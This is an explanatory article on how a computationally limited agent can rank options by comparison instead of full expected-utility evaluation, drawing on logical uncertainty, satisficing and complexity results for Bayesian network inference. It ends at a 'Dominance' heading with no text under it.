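# Choosing a good option with limited computing time: comparing options instead of evaluating them

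## What does it mean to choose an option without evaluating it?

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, firm or computer program) ought to choose when it does not know for certain what will follow from its choice. The standard answer is that the agent should take the option with the highest expected utility. An option is an action or strategy the agent can choose, and an outcome is one way things may turn out afterwards. The agent gives each outcome a probability, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is under that option, and a utility, a number for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an option is the sum of probability times utility over its possible outcomes.

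Suppose a traveller can reach a harbour by train or by bus. Arriving on time by train is worth 10 to her, and arriving late is worth 0. The bus is cheaper, so arriving on time by bus is worth 12 and arriving late is worth 2. The train is on time with probability 0.9, and the bus with probability 0.6. The expected utility of the train is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and that of the bus is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 2 = 8. She should take the train, even though the best possible outcome is arriving on time by bus.

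She reached her answer by evaluating both options, that is, by computing each one's expected utility as a number. This took four multiplications. With thousands of interacting variables instead of one timetable, an agent may run out of time before it finishes the sum for its first option.

Now suppose both routes end at a ferry, which has the same chance q of sailing whichever route she takes, and the whole trip is worth nothing if it doesn't sail. The train is now worth 9q and the bus 8q. She may have no idea what q is, and finding out might take an afternoon with a weather model. But 9q is at least as large as 8q for every q between 0 and 1, so she can take the train without knowing what either option is worth. This is a comparison, meaning a demonstration that one option's expected utility is at least as large as another's, whether or not anyone knows either number. It works here because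 the unknown factor multiplies both sides equally. If the two routes led to different ferries, with separate chances q and r of sailing, she would have to compare 9q with 8r, which requires knowing something about the two chances.

### The criterion and the procedure

"Take the option with the highest expected utility" is a criterion for which choices are right. Computing every expected utility and picking the largest is one procedure for meeting that criterion, and there may be others. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses the confusion between the two. Schwarz reports that some authors take the principle of maximizing expected utility to require a man walking to the shop for soap to list, at every step, everything he could do next (turn round, check his laces, hum the national anthem), imagine all the consequences and work out the averages, which nobody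 could do. He answers that the principle specifies which acts an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires, but not how the agent arrives at them. Calculation takes time and effort, and one of his exercises gives a case in which stopping to calculate is generally worse than one of the acts under consideration.

Schwarz acknowledges the puzzle of how an agent could keep choosing the best option without calculating, except by luck. Part of his reply concerns idealized agents, who are already certain of everything that their evidence entails and so have nothing to work out. This doesn't help an agent with limited time. For real agents, he points to habits, plans and simple rules. Someone who has decided to go to the shop can just go, and will usually do as well as someone who reconsiders at each corner. But part of the saving in computation comes from changing the agent's utilities,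 because the agent comes to attach some value to keeping a plan or following a habit. An agent whose goals are fixed in advance cannot make its problem easier in this way.

Another of his remarks is more useful for such an agent. He says that in many situations one act clearly dominates the others, so no sophisticated calculation is necessary. An act dominates another when it does at least as well however the uncertain facts turn out, and strictly better in some cases. The traveller's train does not dominate her bus, because an on-time bus beats a late train, yet she could still rank them without knowing q. Comparison therefore works in more cases than dominance does, and how many more is a large part of the subject.

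The distinction between criterion and procedure allows an agent to skip the calculation but provides no alternative. Research on bounded rationality tries to provide one. The entry *Bounded Rationality* on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, describes the aim as finding a rational approach for an agent with limited resources and knowledge, rather than cataloguing its mistakes.

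### The robot and the trillionth prime

A post by the user Manfred on the same forum, *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*, describes a robot that has ten seconds to pick a digit. The robot gets a cookie if the trillionth prime number ends in that digit. It can't derive the answer in that time, but guessing is better than not answering. Manfred asks what general logic would lead the robot, within the ten seconds, to be indifferent between 1, 3, 7 and 9.

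Manfred's proposal keeps the textbook procedure but uses probabilities that take less computation. The robot starts with a utility function over cookies, a list of possible outcomes, a strategy for each digit, and what it knows about how strategies lead to outcomes. It then calculates what Manfred calls limited-resources probabilities, which start out equal and change as the robot proves theorems. It uses these to compute each strategy's expected utility and follows one of the strategies with the highest. For example, the robot can prove that a large prime cannot end in 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 or 8, because it would then be divisible by 2 or 5. If it has no reason to favor any of the four remaining digits, each has probability 1/4 and, if a cookie is worth 1, an expected utility of 1/4.

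Following the statistician Leonard Savage, Manfred grants that an agent whose choices among bets are consistent must act *as if* it had calculated probabilities, but need not store any. Such an agent can meet the criterion without following the procedure, though Manfred's robot does perform the calculations.

A commenter under the post objected that a more effective robot would look only for the most probable digit, without needing its probability. If it found a reason why no digit is likelier than 3, it could answer 3 without working out that the even digits are impossible. Manfred found this ad hoc because it fails when outcomes differ in utility, and he thought storing a number was a better way to combine many pieces of information. The commenter replied that the robot should then look for the largest product of probability and utility. It can generally do this by finding a way to show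 that A > B, which the commenter said is often possible when the robot can evaluate neither A nor B.

Suppose the game changes so that a correct answer of 7 earns two cookies and a correct answer of 3 earns one. Answering 7 is then at least as good a bet as answering 3 whenever 2 × P(7) ≥ P(3), that is, whenever 3 is at most twice as likely as 7. The robot can establish this bound with a very rough argument, but it would need both probabilities to evaluate the two answers.

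The commenter's position contains three claims, and they can be true or false separately:

- Can an agent show that one option beats another for less than it would cost to evaluate them both, and if so, in what kinds of problem?
- Is reasoning with probabilities as expensive as the commenter held? The argument was that pieces of information are rarely independent of one another, so that outside toy problems an agent often has to consider every possible combination of the variables.
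- How should a limited agent allocate its computing time? The commenter counted the calculation of unneeded probabilities among the least rational uses of it, and thought it worse still to compare two estimates with different errors, such as two sums broken off halfway.

The commenter didn't prove any of these claims, and the original game doesn't help to decide whether they are true. Both robots can quickly rule out six digits but have no quick way to rank the other four, so each picks one of the four and expects to win a quarter of the time. Comparison can only have an advantage in problems where some quick argument separates the leading options. A related LessWrong post, *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons*, starts from the observation that predictions may be vague and value judgments nearly arbitrary. It claims that estimating the value of each of two options and picking the better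 one is not always the optimal way to choose between them. This claim is about the quality of the choice, while the commenter's first claim was mostly about the computing time it takes.

### Uncertainty about what already follows

The definition of a prime number settles the last digit of the trillionth prime. The robot knows the definition but hasn't had time to work out the digit. Uncertainty about a fact that follows from what an agent already knows, but that it has not had time to derive, is called logical uncertainty. It differs from uncertainty about a coin toss or the weather. LessWrong's entry *Logical Uncertainty* gives the example of whether the googolth digit of pi is odd (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). Most people would put the probability at one half, although the answer could not have been otherwise. Schwarz gives a smaller example, an offer of £100 for naming the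 prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Anyone could collect the money by saying "181 and 457", and the fact that this is correct follows from simpler facts that everyone is highly confident of.

By the ordinary rules of probability, anything that follows from certainties is certain. The theory thus assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every consequence of what it knows. Such an agent would be sure of the digit before the game began, so the robot's problem would not arise.

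Without the assumption, the agent must give positive probability to statements that are in fact contradictory. *Logical Uncertainty* illustrates the danger with a bet on the digit of pi. Let Q be whichever answer, odd or even, is false. In classical logic a false mathematical statement implies anything, so Q implies that the bettor will win a billion dollars. If the bettor gives Q a probability of one half, the bet appears to be worth half a billion. Manfred had a similar worry, that his robot would get stuck trying to calculate the utility of a world in which the prime ends in a digit it does not end in. He avoids this by assigning utility only to cookies. The robot's guess has no effect on arithmetic, and the robot is uncertain about which guess leads to the cookie. Later treatments were more systematic. For example, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented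 a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to every statement in a formal language and refines them over time.

The trillionth prime is 29,996,224,275,833, so the winning digit is 3. Whether ten seconds is enough to find it depends on the method. A program that goes through the primes one after another has to cover about thirty trillion numbers, far too many for an ordinary computer in that time. But mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century how to count the primes below a given bound without listing them, and in modern versions of the technique the number of steps grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the bound. For thirty trillion, that is about a billion steps, leaving aside constant factors, which a current processor can do in seconds. The program estimates where the trillionth prime should lie, counts the primes up to that point, and searches the short stretch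 that remains. A robot with this program has little need to guess, so logical uncertainty depends on an agent's algorithms as well as its deadline. The commenter had made a related point, that the robot ought to pass smoothly from guessing to calculating as the game moves to smaller primes.

Another participant in the discussion thought that the example makes probability look more reliable than it is. It is a theorem that in the long run primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 equally often, so an agent that treats the last digit as a random draw will do well over many such questions. Similar reasoning can fail in other parts of mathematics. The number of smooth structures on n-dimensional space (roughly, the essentially different ways of doing calculus on it) is exactly one for every n except 4, and for n = 4 there are uncountably many. An agent that had checked every other dimension and extrapolated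 would be confident that the answer for n = 4 was also one, and it would be wrong. The objection is fair, and it applies to comparisons too. An agent that used the pattern to rank "one" above "more than one" would make the same mistake without computing a probability.

### Taking the first option that is good enough

An older way to deal with limited time is to give up on finding the best option. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people often *satisfice*, meaning they set a level they would be content with, look at options one at a time, and take the first that reaches it. Work on limited decision-makers still uses this idea. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* (2019), for example, describes such a decision-maker as one that will accept any satisficing option, not only the single best one.

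Satisficing and comparison require different knowledge. Suppose the traveller would settle for an option worth 7, and leave out the ferry for now. If she looks at the bus first, she finds that it is worth 8, takes it, and never learns that the train is worth 9. Her regret, the expected utility she loses by not choosing the best option, is 1. With the ferry included, the bus is worth 8q, and she can accept it only if she knows that q is at least 0.875. So the satisficer needs to find out about the weather, which the traveller who compared the two routes could ignore. But a satisficer may be able to stop after one option, while an agent that wants the best of a thousand has to show that its choice is at least as good as the other 999.

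## Why are exact probabilities so costly to compute, and is comparing any cheaper?

The commenter in the discussion of the robot held that reasoning with probabilities takes a great deal of computation outside toy problems, because an agent often has to consider every combination of the variables. In the most direct method, the agent lists every combination of values the variables can take, with a probability for each, and adds up the probabilities of the rows in which the event it cares about happens. For n yes-or-no variables, the list has 2^n rows. Ten variables give 1,024 rows, and 30 give about 1.07 billion, which a computer can get through in seconds. But each further variable doubles the work, and 300 variables would give more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe.

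Computing an expected utility takes the same effort as computing a probability, since the agent only has to multiply each row's probability by the row's utility before adding. But the agent's choice changes the probabilities, so the agent needs a separate sum for every option.

### Loops

Calculating each variable's probability from a single stored probability for each variable it depends on is a shortcut that fails when two paths from the same source meet again. For example, let A be the toss of a fair coin, let B and C each copy the result of A, and let D be the event that B and C both show heads. B and C each show heads with probability 1/2, so multiplying gives 1/4 for D. But B and C always agree, so D happens whenever A lands heads, and its true probability is 1/2.

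Multiplying is valid only for independent events, and the two stored numbers don't show whether B and C are independent. The mistake can change a decision. If a bet costs 1 and returns 3 when D happens, an agent that believes D has probability 1/4 expects to get back 0.75 and declines, although the bet returns 1.5 on average.

The agent can repair the calculation by treating the two results of A separately. If A is heads, D is certain, and if A is tails, D is impossible. The average is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2. Suermondt and Cooper (1990), in *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets*, study this repair for graphs with many loops. The agent picks a set of variables, called the loop cutset, and breaks every loop by fixing their values. It runs the loop-free calculation once for each combination of those values and averages the results. A cutset of ten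 yes-or-no variables requires 1,024 runs, so it is important to keep the cutset small. Suermondt and Cooper proved that finding the best cutset is NP-hard, a kind of difficulty explained below. They also gave a rule of thumb that finds a small one in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

### Eliminating variables one at a time

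The graph in the coin example is a small Bayesian network. Each variable has arrows coming from its parents, the variables it directly depends on, and a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of any full set of values for the variables is the product of one entry from each table. This takes much less storage than listing the probability of every such set. If 30 yes-or-no variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, 59 numbers describe the whole distribution, one for the first variable and two for each of the others.

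The agent still has to compute the sum, and the network can make this easier too. Suppose the agent wants the probability that a delivery will be late. A storm comes on one night in five. The ferry to an island is out of service with probability 0.5 after a storm and 0.1 otherwise, and the coast road floods with probability 0.6 after a storm and 0.1 otherwise. The delivery is late with probability 1 if the ferry is out and the road is flooded, 0.5 if only the ferry is out, 0.25 if only the road is flooded, and 0 if both are open.

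Park and Darwiche (2004) describe the standard procedure, variable elimination, in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*. The agent picks a variable, multiplies all the tables that include it into one table, and sums over the variable's values to remove it. It then puts the resulting table back with the others and picks the next variable.

The agent might start with the storm. The tables for the storm, the ferry and the road all mention it. Their product has eight entries, one for each combination of the three variables, and adding each "storm" entry to the matching "no storm" entry leaves four:

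| Ferry | Road | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| out | flooded | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.068 |
| out | open | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.112 |
| running | flooded | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.132 |
| running | open | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.688 |

The table no longer includes the storm, but it still reflects the dependence the storm created between the ferry and the road. The ferry is out with probability 0.18 and the road is flooded with probability 0.20, so an agent that multiplied these would get 0.036 for both happening at once, about half the true probability.

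Next the agent eliminates the road by multiplying the four numbers by the delivery table and summing over flooded and open. The probability that the delivery is late and the ferry is out is 0.068 × 1 + 0.112 × 0.5 = 0.124, and the probability that it is late and the ferry is running is 0.132 × 0.25 = 0.033. The agent then eliminates the ferry by adding these two, which gives a 0.157 probability of a late delivery.

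The largest table the agent built had eight entries, while the full list of combinations has 16. The difference is small here, but it grows quickly as the chain gets longer. Suppose each late delivery makes trouble for another ferry and another road, which affect another delivery, and so on for ten stages. The chain then has 31 variables and about two billion combinations, but the agent can work down it in 30 steps without building a table of more than eight entries.

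The order of elimination matters. If one storm affects 30 separate roads, an agent that starts with the roads handles only small tables. An agent that starts with the storm has to multiply all the tables together, which produces a table of 31 variables. For yes-or-no variables, Park and Darwiche define the width of an order as the number of variables in its largest table, minus one. The treewidth of a network is the smallest width of any order. The delivery network and the ten-stage chain both have treewidth 2.

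With a good order, the computing time for variable elimination grows in proportion to the number of variables but exponentially with the treewidth. The commenter was therefore too pessimistic about long, thin networks, but much closer to right about networks where influences run in every direction. Suppose a map is divided into a grid of 40 by 40 squares, each with a yes-or-no variable for whether it is on fire and a direct link to its neighbours. This network has a treewidth of at least 40, so every order leads to a table of at least 2^41 entries, more than two trillion.

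### Counting the ways a formula can be true

Variable elimination is one method, and a cleverer one might avoid the large tables. Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no method does so for every network. The argument goes through logical formulas such as

(x or y) and (not x or z).

Each bracket is a clause, and an assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. Of the eight possible assignments here, four satisfy the formula. If x is true then z has to be true and y can be either, and if x is false then y has to be true and z can be either. One can ask several questions about such a formula:

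- Does any assignment satisfy it? This is a problem in NP, the class of problems where anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, though finding one may take very long.
- How many assignments satisfy it? Counting problems of this kind make up the class #P (pronounced "sharp P").
- Do at least half of the assignments satisfy it? This majority problem belongs to PP, which contains the yes-or-no questions about whether a count reaches half of the total. The answer can depend on a single assignment. As *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) puts it in general terms, the margin over one half may be exponentially small in the size of the input.

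A problem is hard for a class if an efficient method for it would yield an efficient method for every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Deciding whether any assignment satisfies a formula is NP-complete. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem. Most computer scientists believe none exists, but nobody has proved it.

A Bayesian network can represent a logical formula. Park and Darwiche represent each variable of the formula by a network variable that is true with probability 1/2. They add a further variable for each "and", "or" and "not", with a table of zeros and ones that reproduces the logic. If the formula has n variables and m satisfying assignments, the network variable for the whole formula is true with probability m/2^n, which is 4/8 in the example. An agent that computes this probability exactly can multiply it by 2^n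 to get the number of satisfying assignments. Even to find out whether the probability is above zero, the agent has to solve the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any assignment satisfies the formula.

This is essentially why exact inference is NP-hard, as the computer scientist Gregory Cooper showed in 1990. In Huggins's 2013 summary of that decade's results, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, the size of the problem is the total size of the probability tables. Cooper's result also depends on allowing every kind of network and letting any variable be observed, according to *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* (1991). It does not rule out fast methods for particular classes of network.

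Counting the solutions to a formula can be hard even when finding one is trivial. In *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1993), Dan Roth showed that counting is intractable for monotone formulas, which contain no "not", although making every variable true always satisfies them. He showed the same for Horn formulas, a restricted type that rule-based systems use because a program can test in linear time whether one is satisfiable. An agent that can quickly work out what is possible may therefore still be unable to work out how likely it is.

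*The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) gives a lower bound on the time inference takes in networks with large treewidth. The bound assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than the usual assumption about NP. Under this hypothesis, deciding whether some assignment satisfies a formula with n variables, three to a clause, takes at least c^n steps in the worst case, for some constant c greater than 1. Let s be the size of the network and t its treewidth, measured on an undirected version of the graph with extra links between variables that share a child. If the hypothesis is true, no method that accepts arbitrary networks can run in time s raised to a power that grows more slowly than t / log t, even if that time may be multiplied by any computable function of the graph. The bound holds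 even for deciding whether a probability is greater than zero. Variable elimination is therefore close to the best that a general method can do.

### Approximate answers

In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that even approximating a probability is hard in general. This matters because an agent choosing between options seldom needs a probability to ten decimal places, so the difficulty of exact computation might not matter much if good approximations took little computing time. Huggins states the result for two kinds of approximation. An absolute approximation lies within a fixed distance ε of the true probability, and a relative approximation lies within a factor of 1 + ε. Computing either is NP-hard. Using a randomized method that is right with high probability doesn't help, unless randomized methods can solve every problem in NP efficiently, which few researchers expect.

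Relative approximation is hard because an estimate within some factor of the truth is zero exactly when the truth is zero, so it shows whether V can be true at all. Absolute approximation becomes hard once the agent has observed something. Suppose a formula F has m satisfying assignments, and we choose an assignment at random and separately toss a coin. The agent learns only that either the coin landed heads and the assignment satisfies F, or the coin landed tails and the assignment makes every variable in F true. The tails case covers exactly one assignment, so the probability of heads, given what the agent has learned, is m/(m + 1). This is 0 if no assignment satisfies F and at least 1/2 otherwise, so an agent that could estimate it to within 0.2 would know whether F is satisfiable.

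The agent in this example has observed a single fact. Dagum and Luby confirm in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (1997) that one observed variable is enough to make approximation NP-hard if the network may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. The same paper shows that a randomized method can find a relative approximation in polynomial time for networks without such extreme values. In Huggins's explanation of this condition, each value of each variable has a ratio, which is the highest probability that any combination of the parents' values gives it divided by the lowest. The result holds if the largest of these ratios grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the network. Park and Darwiche, describing the same work, also mention a constant limit on the number of observed variables.

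In the delivery network, the road floods with probability 0.6 after a storm and 0.1 otherwise, and this ratio of 6 meets the condition. The delivery violates it, because the probability of being late is 1 in one case and 0 in another. These zeros and ones allow a network to represent a formula, and Huggins concludes that the difficulty comes from variables that are close to deterministic. Many practical problems contain such variables, since machines, contracts and timetables follow fixed rules.

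Researchers have also tried weakened forms of counting, hoping to save time. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (2019) examines several of these and finds that they do not really make the problem efficient in the sense of complexity theory.

### What sampling costs

When an agent has observed nothing, it can estimate a probability by simulation. It draws a value for each variable, parents before children, and repeats this N times. Its estimate is the fraction of samples in which the event happens. If the true probability is p, the typical error is the square root of p(1 − p)/N, which is at most 1/(2√N). So 100 samples give a typical error of at most 5 percentage points, and 10,000 samples at most half a point. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

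The number of variables does not appear in this formula, so a network of a thousand variables needs no more samples than a network of ten, although each sample takes longer to draw. For an agent that can tolerate an error of a percentage point or two, sampling is a big improvement over the table with 2^n rows.

Sampling can badly misjudge a plan when rare outcomes have large effects. Suppose a plan gains 1, except for a one-in-a-million chance that it loses 2 million. Its expected utility is roughly 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent should refuse it. If the agent simulates the plan 10,000 times, there is a 99 percent chance that the loss never appears and the agent estimates the plan's value as 1. To estimate the probability of the loss to within about a tenth of its true value, the agent would need around 100 million samples.

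Observations cause the same problem. The simplest way to account for one is to discard every sample that is inconsistent with it. If the observation had a probability of one in a billion, the agent will draw an average of a billion samples for each one it keeps.

### Whether comparing avoids the cost

These hardness results are all about computing probabilities, which the commenter advised avoiding. An agent that only wants to know which option is better might therefore hope that the results don't apply to it.

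Suppose option a pays 1 if a random assignment satisfies a formula F, and option b pays 1 with probability 1/2. The expected utility of a is the fraction of assignments that satisfy F, so a is at least as good as b exactly when at least half of the assignments satisfy F. Deciding whether this holds is the majority problem, which John Gill and Janos Simon proved PP-complete in the 1970s.

Comparisons of this kind are enough to recover the exact value of a. The agent can replace b with a lottery that pays 1 with an adjustable probability q. Suppose F has three variables and five of its eight assignments satisfy it, so a is worth 5/8, though the agent doesn't know this. The agent first asks whether a is at least as good as the lottery with q = 1/2. The answer is yes, so a is worth at least 1/2. With q = 3/4 the answer is no, so a is worth less than 3/4. With q = 5/8 the answer is yes, so a is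 worth at least 5/8. Since the value has to be a multiple of 1/8, it is 5/8.

Each comparison halves the range, so k comparisons locate the value of a to within 2^−k. With n variables, n + 1 comparisons are always enough to find the exact count, so 30 variables need at most 31. If each comparison took a thousandth of the time supposedly needed for a full evaluation, the agent could evaluate a in about a thirtieth of that time. A method that could compare any two options quickly could therefore evaluate them quickly too.

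One might object that this requires a method that handles every value of q. But comparisons with a fair coin are enough, by a construction that Akmal and Williams (2021), in *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time*, explain. To test whether at least s assignments satisfy F, write a second formula G over the same variables that exactly 2^n − s assignments satisfy, add one new variable w, and form

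H = (w or F) and (not w or G).

H matches F when w is false and G when w is true. The number of assignments that satisfy H is therefore the number that satisfy F plus 2^n − s, out of 2^(n+1) in all. This is at least half of the total exactly when F has at least s satisfying assignments. In the example where F has five, testing for s = 6 requires a G with two. H then has 7 of 16, which is less than half, so F has fewer than six.

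In the worst case, comparing options is faster than evaluating them by at most a factor of about n, which is small next to 2^n. Any larger speedup depends on some feature of the particular pair of options. In the harbour example, the chance q of the ferry sailing could be the probability that a random assignment satisfies some enormous formula. The traveller could not feasibly compute 9q or 8q, but would still know immediately that 9q is at least as large as 8q.

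### How much a wrong answer costs

Some hard cases of the majority problem should matter little to an agent, because the two options are almost equally good. Suppose F is true for one assignment fewer than half, so b is better than a by 2^−n. The agent would need about 4^(n−1) samples to bring a simulation's typical error down to that size. For n = 30, that is far more than the billion rows of the full table. But if the agent picks a without finding out which is better, its regret is only 2^−n, which is less than a billionth. If the difference were 0.1, a few hundred samples would probably show which option is better.

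But some hard comparisons have a lot at stake. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which has learned that either the coin landed heads and the assignment satisfies F, or it landed tails and every variable is true, must choose between a bet that pays 1 on heads and a lottery that pays 1 with probability 1/4. If nothing satisfies F, the bet is worth 0, and otherwise it is worth at least 1/2. The wrong choice therefore loses at least 1/4 in expected value, and no efficient method can always avoid it unless every problem in NP has an efficient solution. Extreme payoffs can also make a high-stakes comparison hard, even if the agent has observed nothing. If option a pays 2^n for a satisfying assignment, it is worth exactly m, the number of such assignments, so comparing it with a sure payment of 1/2 means finding out whether m is zero.

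### A case where comparing is much easier

The argument that turns comparisons into an evaluation needs reference options, and some kinds of problem don't have enough of them. Akmal and Williams found an example in formulas with at most k variables per clause, for some fixed k such as 3. Counting the satisfying assignments of such formulas is #P-complete even for k = 2, and several papers had asserted that the majority problem was hard for them as well. Akmal and Williams proved that it takes only linear time, and so does testing whether the fraction of satisfying assignments reaches any other fixed threshold, such as 1/3. The best earlier method took exponential time.

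The case k = 2 shows how this is possible. A clause such as (x or y) is true for three quarters of all assignments. If three such clauses have no variables in common, they are independent, and all three are true for at most (3/4)^3 = 27/64 of assignments, or about 42 percent. So as soon as a program finds three clauses that share no variables, it can answer that the formula falls short of half. If it can find at most two, every other clause must contain at least one of their variables, of which there are at most four. The program tries the 16 ways of setting these four variables. Each setting leaves clauses with at most one variable, which makes the satisfying assignments easy to count. The program thus counts only when counting is easy, and otherwise relies on an upper bound, which doesn't give the exact total. For larger k the proof is longer but builds on the same idea.

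The repeated-comparison argument fails here because short clauses cannot express the formula G. A single clause of three variables excludes an eighth of all assignments, so no formula of this type is satisfied by more than seven eighths of the assignments but not all of them. Without G, the program cannot turn tests against a fixed threshold into tests against every threshold.

Small changes to the problem can make it hard again. If the formula may contain one additional clause of any length, the majority problem is PP-complete for k of 4 or more. Even without that clause, asking about "more than half" instead of "at least half" makes the problem NP-complete for k of 4 or more. So for the same formula, it can be easy to decide whether an option is at least as good as a coin toss but hard to decide whether it is strictly better.

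### Options made of many smaller choices

So far the agent has had only two options, but an option is often a plan made up of many smaller decisions, and 30 yes-or-no decisions give about a billion plans. Park and Darwiche studied the closely related problem of finding the most probable combination of values for some variables in a network when the others are uncertain. A typical use is diagnosis, where an engineer wants the most likely combination of working and broken parts but doesn't care about the signals that pass between them.

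Park and Darwiche compare finding the likeliest combination of values for only some of the unknown variables with two simpler problems. The first is finding the likeliest values of all the unknown variables together. Any proposed answer is easy to score by multiplying one entry from each table, so the difficulty is only in the search, and the problem is NP-complete. The second is deciding whether the probability of the observations exceeds a given number. This requires adding up many terms but no search, and it is PP-complete. When only some of the variables matter, the search covers exponentially many candidates, and scoring each one means solving a PP-complete problem. Park and Darwiche proved that this problem is NP^PP-complete. They also showed that no efficient method can guarantee an answer within any given factor of the best unless NP-complete problems can be solved efficiently.

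A planner is in the same position, because it searches for a setting of the variables it controls that makes most outcomes of the remaining, random variables good. Akmal and Williams note that researchers use this version to show that problems in probabilistic planning are hard. If the agent has only a short list of options, the only difficulty is judging each one. If it has exponentially many, the search may be hard even where judging is easy. The diagnosis problem remains NP-complete on polytrees, which are networks without loops, where inference is fast as long as no variable has too many parents. It becomes tractable when the treewidth is small, the variables have few possible values, and the best answer has a high probability (Kwisthout, 2015).

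### What the worst case leaves open

A worst-case result shows that every method is slow on some inputs, but not which inputs an agent will meet. Kwisthout and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own theorem, which concerns methods that must accept any network. A method designed for networks with some special arrangement of links might still be fast at large treewidth, and they leave open whether such arrangements exist.

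Decision problems differ in the same way. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) write in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that the policies recommended by expected utility theory are intractable to calculate except in very restricted classes of problem. One important exception is when an agent can always see the current state of its surroundings and knows how likely each action is to lead to each next state. Efficient algorithms can then calculate its best policy. No efficient algorithm is known for the exact best policy if the agent sees only part of the state or has to learn the probabilities as it goes.

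The number of variables in a formula is a poor guide to how hard it is to count the formula's satisfying assignments exactly. Exact counting programs can finish on some formulas with many thousands of variables, typically ones that describe circuits or software and break up into loosely connected parts, but a few hundred variables can be too many when the clauses are chosen at random.

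## How can one option be shown better than another when neither has been evaluated?

To rank two options, A and B, an agent needs only the sign of the expected utility of A minus that of B. No method finds this sign with little computation for every pair, but often the hardest parts of both calculations cancel in the subtraction, or the two expected utilities are so far apart that rough bounds on each are enough.

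### Cancelling what two options share

The traveller could ignore the ferry because its chance of sailing multiplied the value of both routes. Similarly, a firm choosing between two products that both need a licence can ignore the licence if it has the same unknown chance p of getting one for either product. With the licence, product A succeeds with probability 0.6 and pays 10, while B succeeds with probability 0.5 and pays 11. Every other outcome pays 0. A is therefore worth 0.6p × 10 = 6p, and B is worth 0.5p × 11 = 5.5p. A is better for every p above 0, and if p is 0, the choice doesn't matter.

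This comparison can fail if the factor differs even slightly between the options. If the licence could be up to 1.2 times as likely for B as for A, then B might be worth 0.5 × 1.2p × 11 = 6.6p, and the firm could no longer rank them. The factor also must not be negative. If it were a profit per unit that turned out to be a loss, the option that multiplied it by the larger number would be worse.

A fixed cost can also make the comparison depend on p. If A costs 0.1 more to set up, whether or not the licence comes through, it is better only when 6p − 0.1 is greater than 5.5p, that is, when p is above 0.2. The firm then has to know whether p is above 0.2, but not its exact value.

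Cancellation also works for quantities that the agent adds. Let S be the expected profit from the rest of the firm's business, which a choice between two suppliers does not affect. Supplier A adds 1 to it and supplier B adds nothing, so the options are worth S + 1 and S. Subtracting one from the other cancels S and shows that A is better by exactly 1. Evaluating each option separately is less effective. If the firm knows only that S lies between 3 and 8, then A is worth between 4 and 9 and B between 3 and 8. These ranges overlap, so they do not show which supplier is better, and the firm would have to narrow S down to a range less than 1 wide to separate them.

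The two options have to contain the same S, not just two quantities with the same range. If A were worth S + 1 and B were worth some other quantity between 3 and 8, the difference could be anything from −4 to 6. The supplier's contribution can depend on how the rest of the business goes, because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations even when the parts are related. The same isn't generally true of products, so in the licence example 0.6 and 0.5 have to be the chances of success *given* that the firm gets the licence.

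A problem can call for both kinds of cancellation. Suppose the firm can sell its equipment for f when a product fails or gets no licence. Option A is then worth f + 0.6p(10 − f), and B is worth f + 0.5p(11 − f). The firm can cancel the added f and then the common factor p, which leaves 0.6(10 − f) to compare with 0.5(11 − f). A is better when f is below 5, and B is better when it is above 5. The firm therefore needs a rough estimate of f, but it can still ignore p, the chance of getting a licence.

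### Bounds that do not overlap

When options A and B have nothing in common, an agent can show that A is better by finding a lower bound on A's value that exceeds an upper bound on B's. A must then be worth more than B, because A is worth at least its lower bound and B is worth at most its upper bound.

An unfinished calculation can supply such bounds. Suppose every outcome has a utility between 0 and 10. The agent has gone through outcomes of A that make up 0.7 of the total probability, and their contributions add up to 5.6. The remaining 0.3 must contribute between 0 and 3, so A is worth between 5.6 and 8.6. For B, the agent has covered 0.6 of the probability, and the sum so far is 1.2. The rest can add at most 4, so B is worth at most 5.2. Since this is less than the minimum for A, the agent can stop both calculations and take A.

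The commenter in the discussion of the robot warned against comparing two unfinished sums. The warning is sound if the agent compares only the subtotals. Suppose no outcome is worth more than 10, and the agent has covered 0.9 of A's probability for a subtotal of 5.6 and 0.3 of B's for a subtotal of 2.7. A has the larger subtotal, but it can reach at most 6.6, while B may be worth as much as 9.7. The agent needs to track how much probability remains and the best and worst outcomes it could contain. If a single outcome could be worth a million, leaving 0.3 of the probability unexplored would make the upper bound useless.

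It usually helps to cancel the terms that two options share before looking for bounds. If A is worth S + T and B is worth S + R, where T is at least 2 and R is at most 1.5, the agent can show that A is better even if it knows nothing about S. Bounds become more useful when there are many options, since one good lower bound can then eliminate several others.

### Dominance

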